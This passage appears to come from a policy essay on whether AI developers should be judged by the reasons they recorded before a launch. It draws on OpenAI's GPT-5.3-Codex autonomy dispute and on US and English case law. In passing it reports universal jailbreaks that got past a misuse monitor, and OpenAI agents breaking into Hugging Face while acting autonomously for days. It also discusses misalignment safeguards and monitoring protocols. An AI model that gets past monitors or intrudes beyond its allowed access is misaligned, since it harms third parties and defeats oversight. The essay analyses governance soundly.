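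OpenAI's reading has some logic, because the only risk in the table that the misalignment safeguards clearly address depends on autonomy, and it may seem pointless to require them when that risk cannot arise. The reading also has some outside support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong before the dispute, called the role of autonomy confusing and suggested that it might be the crucial trigger for these safeguards. But the reviewer was mostly wondering whether autonomy would also trigger the safeguards for other models, such as those rated High in biology, and still listed them as "probably" required for High cybersecurity models.

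An appendix to the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. It lists claims OpenAI could make to show that it has enough protection against a misaligned model. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI could support with tests showing that the model cannot act on its own for long. If the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could hardly ever make that claim. The more natural reading is that every High cybersecurity model in large-scale internal use needs protection against misalignment, and that proving the model lacks autonomy is one way to meet that requirement.

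The two readings therefore differ mainly over the burden of proof. On the natural reading, OpenAI had to write up its evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy and have the Safety Advisory Group assess it, whereas on OpenAI's reading, it needed such a report only if the model turned out to be autonomous.

thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, found nothing ambiguous in the rule, and neither did Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin thought OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous to avoid admitting that it hadn't followed them. That goes further than the public evidence, because a company can misread its own document in good faith. But the text does favor the critics.

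### Convenient readings

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 2012 in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham*. Two employees of a drug company who promoted its medicines to doctors had sued for overtime pay. An "outside salesman" was not entitled to it under the law, and the Department of Labor had explained that term in regulations. At the time, courts usually accepted an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation unless the reading was plainly wrong.

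The department supported the employees. It first told appeals courts that a salesman must complete a transaction, but in the Supreme Court it argued that he must transfer ownership of what he sells. These employees did neither, since they could only ask doctors to prescribe. But drug companies had treated such staff as exempt for decades, and the department had never taken action against the companies.

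Justice Samuel Alito, writing for five justices, refused to defer to the department, explaining that courts should not defer to a "convenient litigating position" or an after-the-fact defense of what an agency has already done. He was also concerned that employers would owe large sums for conduct nobody had warned them about. The majority interpreted the law itself and ruled for the company. The four dissenters would have ruled for the employees but agreed that the department's changing view deserved no special weight. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Court added that judges should not defer until they have tried to resolve any ambiguity themselves.

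A reviewer who followed these cases would read the framework as if OpenAI had never offered its own reading. That reading could still prevail, but it probably would not. There is further reason for caution because OpenAI's reading spared OpenAI itself some work, whereas the department's new reading in *Christopher* would have cost other people money. Alito's concern about surprise applies less well here because nobody was going to fine OpenAI's readers, though they could still fairly complain that OpenAI had narrowed a promise after they read it.

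xAI had even less to work with in August 2025. According to Gallagher, its framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company said that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. OpenAI could at least point to the words "in conjunction with" in its own document. xAI would need something similar, such as a draft from before the launch that limited the rule to general chatbots.

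### What an earlier record would add

Even if OpenAI read its rule correctly, it needed grounds for thinking that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. In the card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and had used proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes through the command line. It did not say what score would have indicated autonomy. thezvi reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on a version of that benchmark, against 64% for the previous Codex model and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

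Other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI described the model's results in simulated network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it keep making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. But the model failed every challenge in an outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI found no sign that it was inclined to escape or sabotage research.

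thezvi's strongest objection is that OpenAI used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, yet it treated the model as lacking autonomy without ruling autonomy out either. OpenAI could reply that autonomy is only a "research category" in its framework and has no High threshold. That reply creates another difficulty, because OpenAI would then have made a required safeguard depend on a capability that it had no settled way to measure.

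On 10 February, a spokesperson told *Fortune* that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The card did not include the group's view on autonomy. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so it should be easy to check when the group reached that view. The spokesperson was summarizing an existing judgment if minutes from before 5 February set out the proxy scores and the group's conclusion, but was giving a new reason if the members first gave their opinion after the complaint.

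The same card's section on misuse by outsiders is much better. OpenAI described it as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, and wrote that the report had informed the group's finding that the safeguards were good enough. A reviewer could ask for the report and compare it with the card. For instance, hired attackers had found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably got past a monitor meant to block harmful requests, and OpenAI decided these were no reason to delay. The reviewer could check whether the group knew about all six.

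On misalignment, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report, because OpenAI reviewed the model's activity only afterwards and so could not prevent harm. OpenAI did think the monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

Other internal records would help, most directly the framework's drafting history. A comment from early 2025 reading "only if the model is also autonomous" would show that OpenAI did intend the meaning it says it intended, though it would not make the published text clearer. Minutes in which staff applied the rule to a hypothetical model would help in the same way.

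The reviewer would also want to know when "recently" was. OpenAI wrote in its November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* card that it expected models to reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". If somebody noticed the ambiguity then, OpenAI had more than two months to put a clarification through the safety group and the chief executive. If nobody noticed until GPT-5.3-Codex had its rating, the reading looks more convenient. It could still be honest, because people often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to use it.

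Finally, the reviewer would need the dates of internal use. The safeguard concerns internal deployment, so the launch on 5 February may be the wrong date to measure from. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, staff had used early versions of the model to improve its training and support the deployment of later versions. If that use was already large-scale, the card was a late explanation of an earlier decision. But OpenAI may not have rated the model High until just before the launch, in which case the rule would not have applied to most of that use. A dated note of the rating would show when the rule began to apply.

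Without these records, a strict reviewer should conclude that OpenAI did not follow its framework. That conclusion would not mean the model was dangerous to use inside the company, and the card contains no evidence that it did harm there.

The argument came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who said that these agents clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. He had a point, because the agents had reportedly worked on their own for days, and OpenAI's own reading would have required the safeguards for them. But their behavior is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, because the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

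OpenAI had still not made the promised clarification. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In September, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not updated the *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025.

### Changing the rule openly

OpenAI could have avoided most of this argument by amending the rule before the launch. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court explained what an agency must do when it changes its policy. For years, the Federal Communications Commission had not punished broadcasters when somebody swore once in passing. It dropped that policy in 2004, and later found that Fox had broken the law by airing two live awards shows in which celebrities swore. It did not fine Fox, because both broadcasts came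 before the change.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons, but need not prove its new policy better than the old one. It may not "simply disregard rules that are still on the books". It must also give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

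Under this approach, a developer that wants to relax a rule has to say so. In its February note, OpenAI presented its position as what the rule had always meant, so it never had to explain why a looser rule would be safe enough. If OpenAI had published an amendment in January, critics would have objected to the change, but a reviewer could have judged the launch by the new text.

Anthropic took the more open route in May 2025, when it was about to launch Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections for models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 includes a standard for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. About a week before the launch on 22 May, Anthropic amended that standard to no longer require the ability to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people at the company who had, or could request,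 access to the systems that process the weights.

Anthropic published the amended policy and considered the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, complained that the company had quietly weakened its standards at the last minute so that it could meet them. He also pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exception covered.

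A strict reviewer following *Fox* would judge the Opus 4 launch by the amended standard, because Anthropic amended it in writing before the launch. The reviewer would still ask why Anthropic changed it. The security team may have argued for months that no company could reliably stop such insiders and that Anthropic had promised too much in the old standard. Or staff may have found out in early May that they would miss the standard, with the launch date already fixed. Either could have led to the same amendment, and a dated memo from the security team would help tell them apart.

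In February 2026 Anthropic made a much bigger change: it dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, explained that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. Whether or not the new policy is wise, his explanation is the kind of openly stated reason that *Fox* calls for. OpenAI may have been under similar pressure that month, since its reading of the rule worked only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy.

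OpenAI's handling of Astra is harder to classify. Its framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards for that level. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any and wrote that it expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it disclosed that Astra might be Critical, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

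OpenAI was slower to change its rules. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as under way. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest run. It now required stronger isolation for any work involving Astra, and monitoring whenever the model used tools. Staff were expected to stop the work if a monitor detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Some Astra training continued under the new controls.

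OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Four days later it rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release "under our Preparedness Framework". Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it had promised to define in advance.

Under *Fox*, OpenAI could replace its rule, but announcing a revision does not replace it. The 2025 text was still in force, so a strict reviewer would ask whether OpenAI had met that text's condition for continuing development. OpenAI could answer that it specified the Critical safeguards in its August and September posts, which described the routes to severe harm and the protections against each. This argument is reasonable because the framework does not require OpenAI to specify them in a particular place. OpenAI could also note that it did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, although in February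 it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as soon as it could not rule that rating out.

OpenAI's answer described safeguards the company had already chosen for Astra, so readers cannot tell whether it first decided what a Critical model would need or wrote down what it had managed to build. An internal standard that the safety group approved before training resumed would show which came first.

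## Whether the bar should apply to a private developer, and how strictly

American judges refuse to uphold an agency's decision on a late reason partly because Congress gave the choice to the agency and not to them. This part of *Chenery* does not carry over to AI. Congress never gave OpenAI or Google the job of deciding which models the public should have, so a reviewer who accepts a company's late reason takes over nobody's statutory role. Anyone who wants to hold developers to their original reasons needs a different argument, and the most plausible one has four premises:

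1. A launch puts risk on people who cannot assess it.
2. Records from the time are the best evidence of whether the developer followed its safety framework.
3. Later reasons are biased and hard to check.
4. People who know that later reasons will not count decide more carefully.

If all of these premises are true, a reviewer should disregard after-the-fact reasons for a launch. The premises about risk and records hold up fairly well. Experiments give some support to the other two, but the experiments alone don't justify the strictest version of the rule.

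### Risk to people who did not agree to it

A customer who distrusts a model can stop using it, but bystanders have no such choice. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's cyber evaluations when OpenAI's agents broke in. Customers can't judge the danger much better than bystanders can, because although they can read Astra's biology scores, they can't repeat the tests without the version that rarely refuses requests.

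Companies generally do not owe the public an explanation for what they sell. A carmaker does not have to publish the argument that persuaded its chief executive to approve a new car. If the car is defective, the people it injures can sue without learning why she approved it.

Corporate law gives business decisions more protection. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues only because a decision seems foolish will usually lose. A developer could fairly ask why a safety reviewer should apply a stricter standard than a court does.

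The business judgment rule governs disputes between directors and shareholders. Shareholders chose to invest, share the profits of a risky launch, and can often sell if they dislike the directors' judgment. None of this is true of the victim of a biological attack. The rule also protects only directors who informed themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent because they had approved the company's sale in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the merger agreement. The court did not need to find that the price was too low.

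Developers have also made promises, such as OpenAI's promise to deploy a model rated High only with adequate safeguards. A reviewer who checks whether OpenAI kept that promise is holding the company to its own published rule, which demands much less than a general duty to explain itself. Because of the objection, though, the bar should cover only release decisions that the framework governs, including a finding that a model falls below a threshold, and not pricing or app design.

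### What a record can prove

Whether a developer followed its framework depends on what it did at the time. Testing a High model today will not show whether OpenAI's staff wrote a Safeguards Report before deploying it. People's memories are a poor substitute for a written record, as Volpe's testimony about the highway showed.

Gaps in a company's records can also be evidence. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream killed three people. A shareholder obtained company records and sued the directors, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Managers had received several reports of contamination in the preceding years, but the board's minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors. The board had no food safety committee and no procedure for receiving such reports. The directors answered that the company had followed food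 regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The court thought this was not enough, and inferred that the directors had made no real effort to oversee the most important risk in their business.

At that stage of a lawsuit, a court must draw reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favor, so the missing minutes did not prove the case, but they led the court to reject the directors' request to dismiss it. A thin record can evidently hurt a private company, even though nobody reviews its decisions under *Overton Park*.

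Someone might object that only actual safety matters. Good meeting records would be little comfort to a family that lost someone to a badly guarded model. Buhl and colleagues take a similar view in their proposal for safety cases, which start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and have to argue that it is safe enough, not just that the developer ran the right tests. A safety case also has to justify the developer's framework, because a developer can follow every rule in a framework whose thresholds are in the wrong place.

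The objection is right that safety is what matters in the end, but it assumes that a reviewer can observe safety fairly directly. If millions of people use a model for six months without a disaster, the safeguards may be good, or perhaps nobody skilled has tried to get around them. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. They describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. When methods for assessing risk are this poor, how a company made its last decision is one of the better clues to how it will make the next one.

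The same uncertainty should make a reviewer wary of impressive files. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective, and that critics say they create false assurance. A complete record can show that a developer followed its procedure, but the reviewer needs other evidence to judge whether the procedure was any good.

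### Reasons written after the choice

The best evidence that people reason worse after committing themselves comes from a psychology experiment in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989). The experimenters asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to be anonymous. Others expected to justify their views to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards.

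Trained scorers then rated the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A one-sided argument scored 1. A score of 3 meant that the writer saw competing considerations, and a score of 5 meant that the writer also worked out how they related to each other. The average scores were as follows:

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Wrote before taking a position | Wrote after taking a position |
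|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Everyone who had to justify a view knew from the start that they would have to. Even so, those who wrote down their thoughts after taking a position produced simpler thoughts than the anonymous participants, who had to justify nothing. Taking a position did not have this effect by itself, since the anonymous participants' thoughts were about equally complex whether they wrote them before or after. The thoughts people wrote afterwards also matched their stated positions more closely. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock described this reaction as the point where people "hunker down and raise the defenses".

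An executive who approves a launch on Monday and hears about a bad test on Wednesday is in much the same position as the people who wrote afterwards, but she has far more to lose. The experiment is only modest evidence about her, because the largest gap in the table is less than one point on a seven-point scale, and the participants had five minutes to list their thoughts on political questions with no correct answer. Complex reasoning is also not always better, since "nobody turned the monitoring on" is a simple thought and an excellent reason not to launch.

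Later reasons can also rest on better facts. By Friday, the company in the Monday example knows the corrected biology score, which it did not know at launch. Its argument about monitoring could be both self-serving and correct, and a reviewer who ignores it loses some information.

Reasons formed before a decision can also be biased. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes research on auditors and salespeople by J. Edward Russo and colleagues. Both groups distorted new information to favor whichever option was ahead while they were still deciding. Making them accountable reduced the distortion somewhat among the salespeople but not among the auditors. The result for auditors is discouraging, because checking evidence is their job. A safety group already leaning towards a launch will probably interpret new test results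 too favorably.

A dated record is therefore valuable even if its writers were biased. They wrote it before they knew what critics would find, so they could not fit their reasons to the criticism, and a reviewer can compare those reasons with the evidence they had. The company, by contrast, wrote Friday's argument about monitoring in response to Wednesday's discovery. To find out whether anyone relied on monitoring on Monday, the reviewer would have to ask the people with the most to lose, who can now have their own model draft a plausible justification in minutes.

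### Whether a bar makes people decide more carefully

People who expect to explain themselves sometimes think harder beforehand. In the 1989 experiment, those who wrote first for someone whose views they did not know had the most complex thoughts of any group. An earlier study, *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987), measured accuracy as well. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 questions on a personality test, then predicted those people's answers to another 16. Participants who learned before seeing the first answers that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate, and judged their own accuracy better, than those who learned afterwards or did not have to justify them.

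This favors telling developers about the bar before they start testing. If a reviewer announces only after a launch that late reasons will not count, the staff will already have interpreted the evidence without knowing the rule.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when having to justify a decision improves it. The law professor Seidenfeld (2001), in *The Psychology of Accountability and Political Review of Agency Rules*, drew four conditions from their review. Decision-makers should know in advance that they will have to explain themselves, but not what the audience wants to hear. They should regard the audience as legitimate, and the audience should judge how they decided rather than whether it likes the result.

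When these conditions aren't met, accountability can make decisions worse. A chapter from the National Academies lists experiments in which being held accountable made people more defensive, more willing to keep spending on a failing project and more easily distracted by irrelevant details.

A bar on late reasons meets some of these conditions better than others. A reviewer can announce it in advance, and it directs attention to how the company decided. It is less certain that the company's staff would see the reviewer as legitimate. Seidenfeld suggests that agency staff who think their White House reviewers are ignorant of the subject may do a shoddy analysis and wait for comments. AI engineers might do the same if their reviewer cannot read a test log.

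The condition about not knowing what the audience wants causes the most trouble. In the 1989 experiment, participants who wrote first moved their positions towards their audience. On a seven-point scale, with higher numbers more liberal, the average was 4.80 for anonymous participants, 5.49 for those expecting to meet a liberal and 4.37 for those expecting to meet a conservative. At a developer, the safety group writes its recommendation for a chief executive who probably wants to launch, and everyone knows it. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that those who had to justify themselves sometimes stressed the information their own circle found acceptable rather than the most accurate. In an advertising agency, for instance, research staff and their supervisors tend to favor numbers, while creative staff tend to favor empathy and personal judgment.

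An outside reviewer could balance the chief executive's influence, but staff would soon learn that reviewer's preferences too. Picking the reviewer from a panel after the decision would help, because staff would be writing for a reader whose views they could not predict.

Seidenfeld (2002), in *Cognitive Loafing, Social Conformity, and Judicial Review of Agency Rulemaking*, applied this psychology to federal agencies. He concluded that strict judicial review makes agency staff take more care when they write rules and so reduces the effect of common biases on their work. This is encouraging because agency officials resemble a developer's staff more closely than participants in laboratory experiments do. But he inferred this from experiments and did not compare agencies under strict and lenient review. He also thought strict review makes rulemaking slower and costlier.

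None of these experiments tested a bar directly. The participants knew that they would have to give reasons, but nobody told them that reasons they thought of later would not count. The research therefore supports making people write their reasons before they decide. Common sense about incentives, rather than the research, suggests that a bar would probably strengthen this effect, because an executive who can always repair the record later has less incentive to get it right before the decision.

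### Less writing, or writing for lawyers

Staff who know that a reviewer will read their messages may stop writing them. Google's employees, for example, discussed business in chats set to delete after 24 hours, and continued to do so after the games company Epic sued Google over its app store. A bar that applied only to what companies write down could make this worse, because any honest doubt an employee recorded could be used against the company.

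The bar also gives a company a reason to keep records. If it writes nothing, a strict reviewer has no reasons to count in its favor, so silence protects it less than it would in an ordinary lawsuit. But this encourages staff to record reasons for a launch, not doubts about it. The red-teamer who wanted to delay the Monday launch would help her employer's case most by raising her concern by phone, which leaves no written record. A file in which nobody objected to the launch of a powerful model is also hard to believe. A reviewer should therefore count a recorded doubt in the company's favor if somebody answered it.

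Other developers may write more because lawyers are reviewing what they write. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, quote the law professor Thomas McGarity on the "Herculean effort" agencies make to assemble a record and an explanation that will survive in court. A safety group that works this way could produce hundreds of careful pages in which the reviewer cannot find the reason for the launch.

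Some of this effort may be useful. Stephenson (2006) proposes in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* that a court can learn something from a thorough explanation even if the judges do not fully understand it. Good explanations take a lot of work, so an agency will produce them only for policies it values highly. A judge who knows less than the agency can therefore take the effort as a sign that the policy is probably worthwhile.

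The length of a report is a poor test of an AI company's case for a release. A developer may expect a launch to bring in billions of dollars, so it would pay for a long report even if the model were dangerous. The effort shows how much the company wants to launch, which the reviewer already knew. A reviewer should give no credit for length, and would do better to ask for two pages that state the reason for the release, the evidence for it and the strongest objection anyone raised.

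### Whether launches would slow down

Legal scholars have argued for decades that judicial review has "ossified" American rulemaking, making it so slow and expensive that agencies avoid it. One of them, Richard Pierce, has described agencies spending five to ten years on a rule and then facing a 50% chance of losing in court. If the bar had a similar effect on AI companies, it could do harm by delaying useful models and safety improvements.

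Yackee and Yackee tested the claim using the rules that Department of the Interior agencies proposed and issued between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years up to 1975 with those after, when courts, presidents and Congress had all tightened their control. They called the evidence of a serious slowdown "mixed at best", and the department still issued large numbers of rules fairly quickly in the later period. Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, although the effect seemed to shrink or reverse for proposals that had been pending for a long time.

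Pierce disagreed in a reply, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, pointing to the many specialists who know particular agencies well and consider the delays a serious problem. Both sides may be right, because most rules are routine, and a few important ones can stall for years without changing the average much. Yackee and Yackee accept that this may have happened to workplace rules on ergonomics. Frontier launches are probably more like those few important rules than like a routine rule from the Interior Department.

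Neither side isolated the effect of barring late reasons. The studies measure the combined effect of what courts, the White House and Congress did. Much of an agency's time also goes into collecting and answering public comments, which nobody proposes for model launches. Writing down a reason that the chief executive already has should take hours. A three-week delay is useful if it happens because nobody can say why the model is safe enough.

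Avoidance seems more dangerous than delay. Yackee and Yackee cite research on the federal auto safety agency, which lost six of twelve court cases about its rules but only one about its recalls. The agency largely stopped writing rules to prevent accidents and turned to recalling defective cars. A developer could respond to the bar by calling more of its launches "experimental", or by making many small updates that each seem too minor to need a recorded reason. The bar should therefore depend on the risk a step creates, whatever the company calls it.

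### How much a late reason should count

A reviewer could apply the bar at several levels of strictness. American courts exclude after-the-fact reasons when they review agency decisions. Under that rule, a reviewer judging Monday's launch would disregard the company's argument about monitoring, however good it was. The rule is easy to predict, and nobody has to guess whether an executive is sincere. But reviewers who follow it will sometimes condemn a decision that somebody made carefully and recorded badly.

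English courts have more discretion to accept reasons given after a decision. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), the council had refused to house a family because it said they had made themselves homeless. When the father challenged the decision, a housing officer swore a statement giving reasons substantially different from those in the council's letter. The Court of Appeal refused to rely on the new reasons and quashed the decision. Lord Justice Hutchison wrote that a court could accept later evidence to clarify reasons and, in exceptional cases, to correct or add to them, but that the purpose of such evidence should generally be "confirmation not contradiction".

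In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), an English judge listed considerations for applying this approach, including whether the new reasons are consistent with the old ones, whether they were the whole deciding body's actual reasons, how long the delay was, and the risk that someone composed them to defend the decision. A reviewer could use the same considerations to give a late reason reduced weight. Suppose five employees, interviewed separately, all remember the chief executive asking about monitoring before the Monday launch. A reviewer applying exclusion would disregard their accounts because nobody wrote the question down at the time, but one using reduced weight could give them some credit.

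With an adverse inference, the reviewer instead assumes that a missing document would have hurt the company that should have kept it. In Epic's lawsuit, the judge told the jury in 2023 that it could assume this about Google's deleted chats. Federal courts allow that instruction for lost electronic records only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. An adverse inference can be harsher than exclusion, because exclusion still leaves a developer with the reasons in its file, whereas a reviewer drawing an adverse inference can treat a missing test report as a failed test.

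Without a bar, the reviewer would just ask whether the monitoring argument is sound. Ordinary courts mostly do this when somebody sues a company for negligence. This approach uses all the available information, but it gives the company little reason to think before Monday and rewards whoever can construct the best argument by Friday.

Giving after-the-fact reasons reduced weight is the fairest choice for launches that took place before a developer knew about the bar. Nobody had told its staff that unrecorded conversations would be disregarded, and the bar cannot improve a decision they have already made. Once a developer has had notice, excluding such reasons is better for launches covered by its framework. Under reduced weight, every dispute would become an argument about how sincere the executives were, and their lawyers would know that a well-prepared statement might still succeed. A developer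 with a dozen employees, who may make these decisions in conversation, could reasonably stay under the reduced-weight rule for longer.

Adverse inferences should be rarer. A reviewer should draw one if staff deleted the red-team channel after hearing about the researcher's discovery, but not if an engineer lost a log while moving files. An exception for emergencies also makes sense. If a company has to release a fix at night because people are misusing its model, it could write down its reasons the next day, as long as it does so before anyone challenges the decision.

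### A bad decision about a safe model

Excluding after-the-fact reasons is tolerable only if the reviewer judges the release decision separately from the model's current safety. Whether the company decided properly depends on what it knew and relied on at the time. But the reviewer should use all the evidence to judge whether the model is safe now, and it would be absurd to ignore a working monitoring system or a newly discovered attack because nobody had mentioned it before the launch.

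American employment law makes a similar distinction. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), a newspaper dismissed Christine McKennon, who was 62, after thirty years. She sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit she admitted that she had copied confidential financial documents while she worked there, and the newspaper said it would have fired her immediately if it had known. Two lower courts thought her misconduct ended her case.

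The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the employer could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have". The copied documents therefore could not excuse the dismissal, but they could limit what she recovered. If the newspaper proved that it would have fired her for the copying alone, she generally could not get her job back, and she could normally recover lost pay only up to the day it found out.

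The comparison is not perfect, because the law prohibited the newspaper from acting on a particular motive, while no general law prohibits a company from launching a model for a bad reason. But a framework can make the reasons matter in a similar way by requiring someone to find the safeguards sufficient before launch. *McKennon*'s treatment of later facts also suits AI well. In the Monday example, good monitoring would not excuse the launch, but it could persuade the reviewer to leave the model available.

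The distinction has to work against developers too, so a good record is no defense for leaving a dangerous model in use. Suppose a company recorded excellent reasons for releasing a model on Monday, and on Thursday someone finds a way around the safeguards that no competent tester would have foreseen. The reviewer should find that the company decided properly, but the company should still close the gap or withdraw the model.

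### What the reviewer should do about it

Any reviewer, even an auditor with no power over the company, can publish a finding. The reviewer should state which recorded reason failed, which late reasons they set aside, and whether they have reached a view on the model's present safety. Without that last point, newspapers will probably report "the company did not justify its launch" as "the model is dangerous". If the failure was small and clearly made no difference, the reviewer can note it in one sentence.

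For a more serious failure, the reviewer should ask for a fresh decision, as courts do when they remand. The company may then use every reason it has, including monitoring. After remand, the SEC reached the same result as before, but Volpe did not. In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) found that challengers obtained major changes after about 40% of remands. According to the law review site Jotwell, William Jordan's 2000 study of 71 cases found that remands did not significantly stop agencies from pursuing their policy goals. These results suggest that remands change many decisions but usually leave agencies able to pursue their goals, which is roughly what a safety reviewer would want.

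The danger shown by the 1989 experiment remains in the second decision, because the people making it have already committed themselves in public. If possible, someone who did not approve the original launch should make the second decision, or at least review it first. At OpenAI, this could be the board's Safety and Security Committee, provided it had not already cleared the model.

A fresh decision also needs a deadline. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, suspect that an agency has almost as much freedom after a remand as before, unless the court gives it a specific order. They contrast two Environmental Protection Agency cases. In 2015 the Supreme Court found that the agency had wrongly ignored costs when it decided to regulate power plants' toxic emissions, and the agency responded by the following April, using evidence it already had. But it repeatedly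 missed its own target dates for answering a 2007 petition to ban a pesticide, until a court ordered a final decision by March 2017. The pesticide case did not involve a remand, but it shows how long an agency can delay when it sets its own timetable.

The trial judge in the DACA case gave the government 90 days to explain its decision more fully. That is too long for a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a company given 90 days could be close to replacing the model by the time it explained the release. Two weeks would be more sensible if the explanation relies on existing evidence, with more time if it requires new laboratory work.

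Whether the model should stay available in the meantime is a separate choice. Courts sometimes send a decision back but leave it in force, which is called remand without vacatur. Under the usual test, which the D.C. Circuit set out in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a court weighs how serious the agency's mistakes are, including how likely the agency is to be able to justify its choice, against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause. In the power plant case, most of the electricity companies that had challenged the rule asked the court to leave it in place because they had already paid for the equipment.

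Users of a model can come to depend on it in the same way. A hospital may have built its records system around it, or a security firm may be halfway through fixing flaws the model found. But the test needs to change for AI, because the main harm from leaving a bad launch in force could be mass deaths rather than wasted money. The decision to pause should depend mostly on how dangerous the model appears now. Poor paperwork alone would not justify a pause, but it would justify asking for evidence of safety within a day or two.

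The company also has options short of shutting the model down. In the Monday example, it could block detailed biology questions until someone had tested the monitoring, and leave the rest of the model running. It could limit access to customers it has vetted, or return to the previous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the tests showed that the monitoring caught nearly every attempt, the reviewer could accept a new decision to restore full access while leaving the finding about Monday in place.

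None of this works once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can take down its own copy, but other people will keep theirs, pass them on and remove the safeguards. Monitoring would not be a good reason for such a release, because the developer cannot watch what people do on their own computers. A fresh decision could affect only new downloads and later versions.

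The developer should therefore wait to release the weights until a reviewer has examined the recorded reasons and given an answer. Hosted models pose a smaller version of the same problem, because a company can switch off a model but cannot take back instructions the model has already given someone. For the most dangerous capabilities, a check before launch is more useful than any remedy afterwards, even for a model that never leaves the company's servers.

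## What developers must already write down, and who may see it

A reviewer who disregards reasons given after a release needs reasons recorded before it. Developers already write down a good deal before a launch because European and American rules and their own frameworks require it. But most of the rules require test results and let developers keep their reasons to themselves. The main exception is a European code that developers sign voluntarily.

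### Reasons for the AI Office

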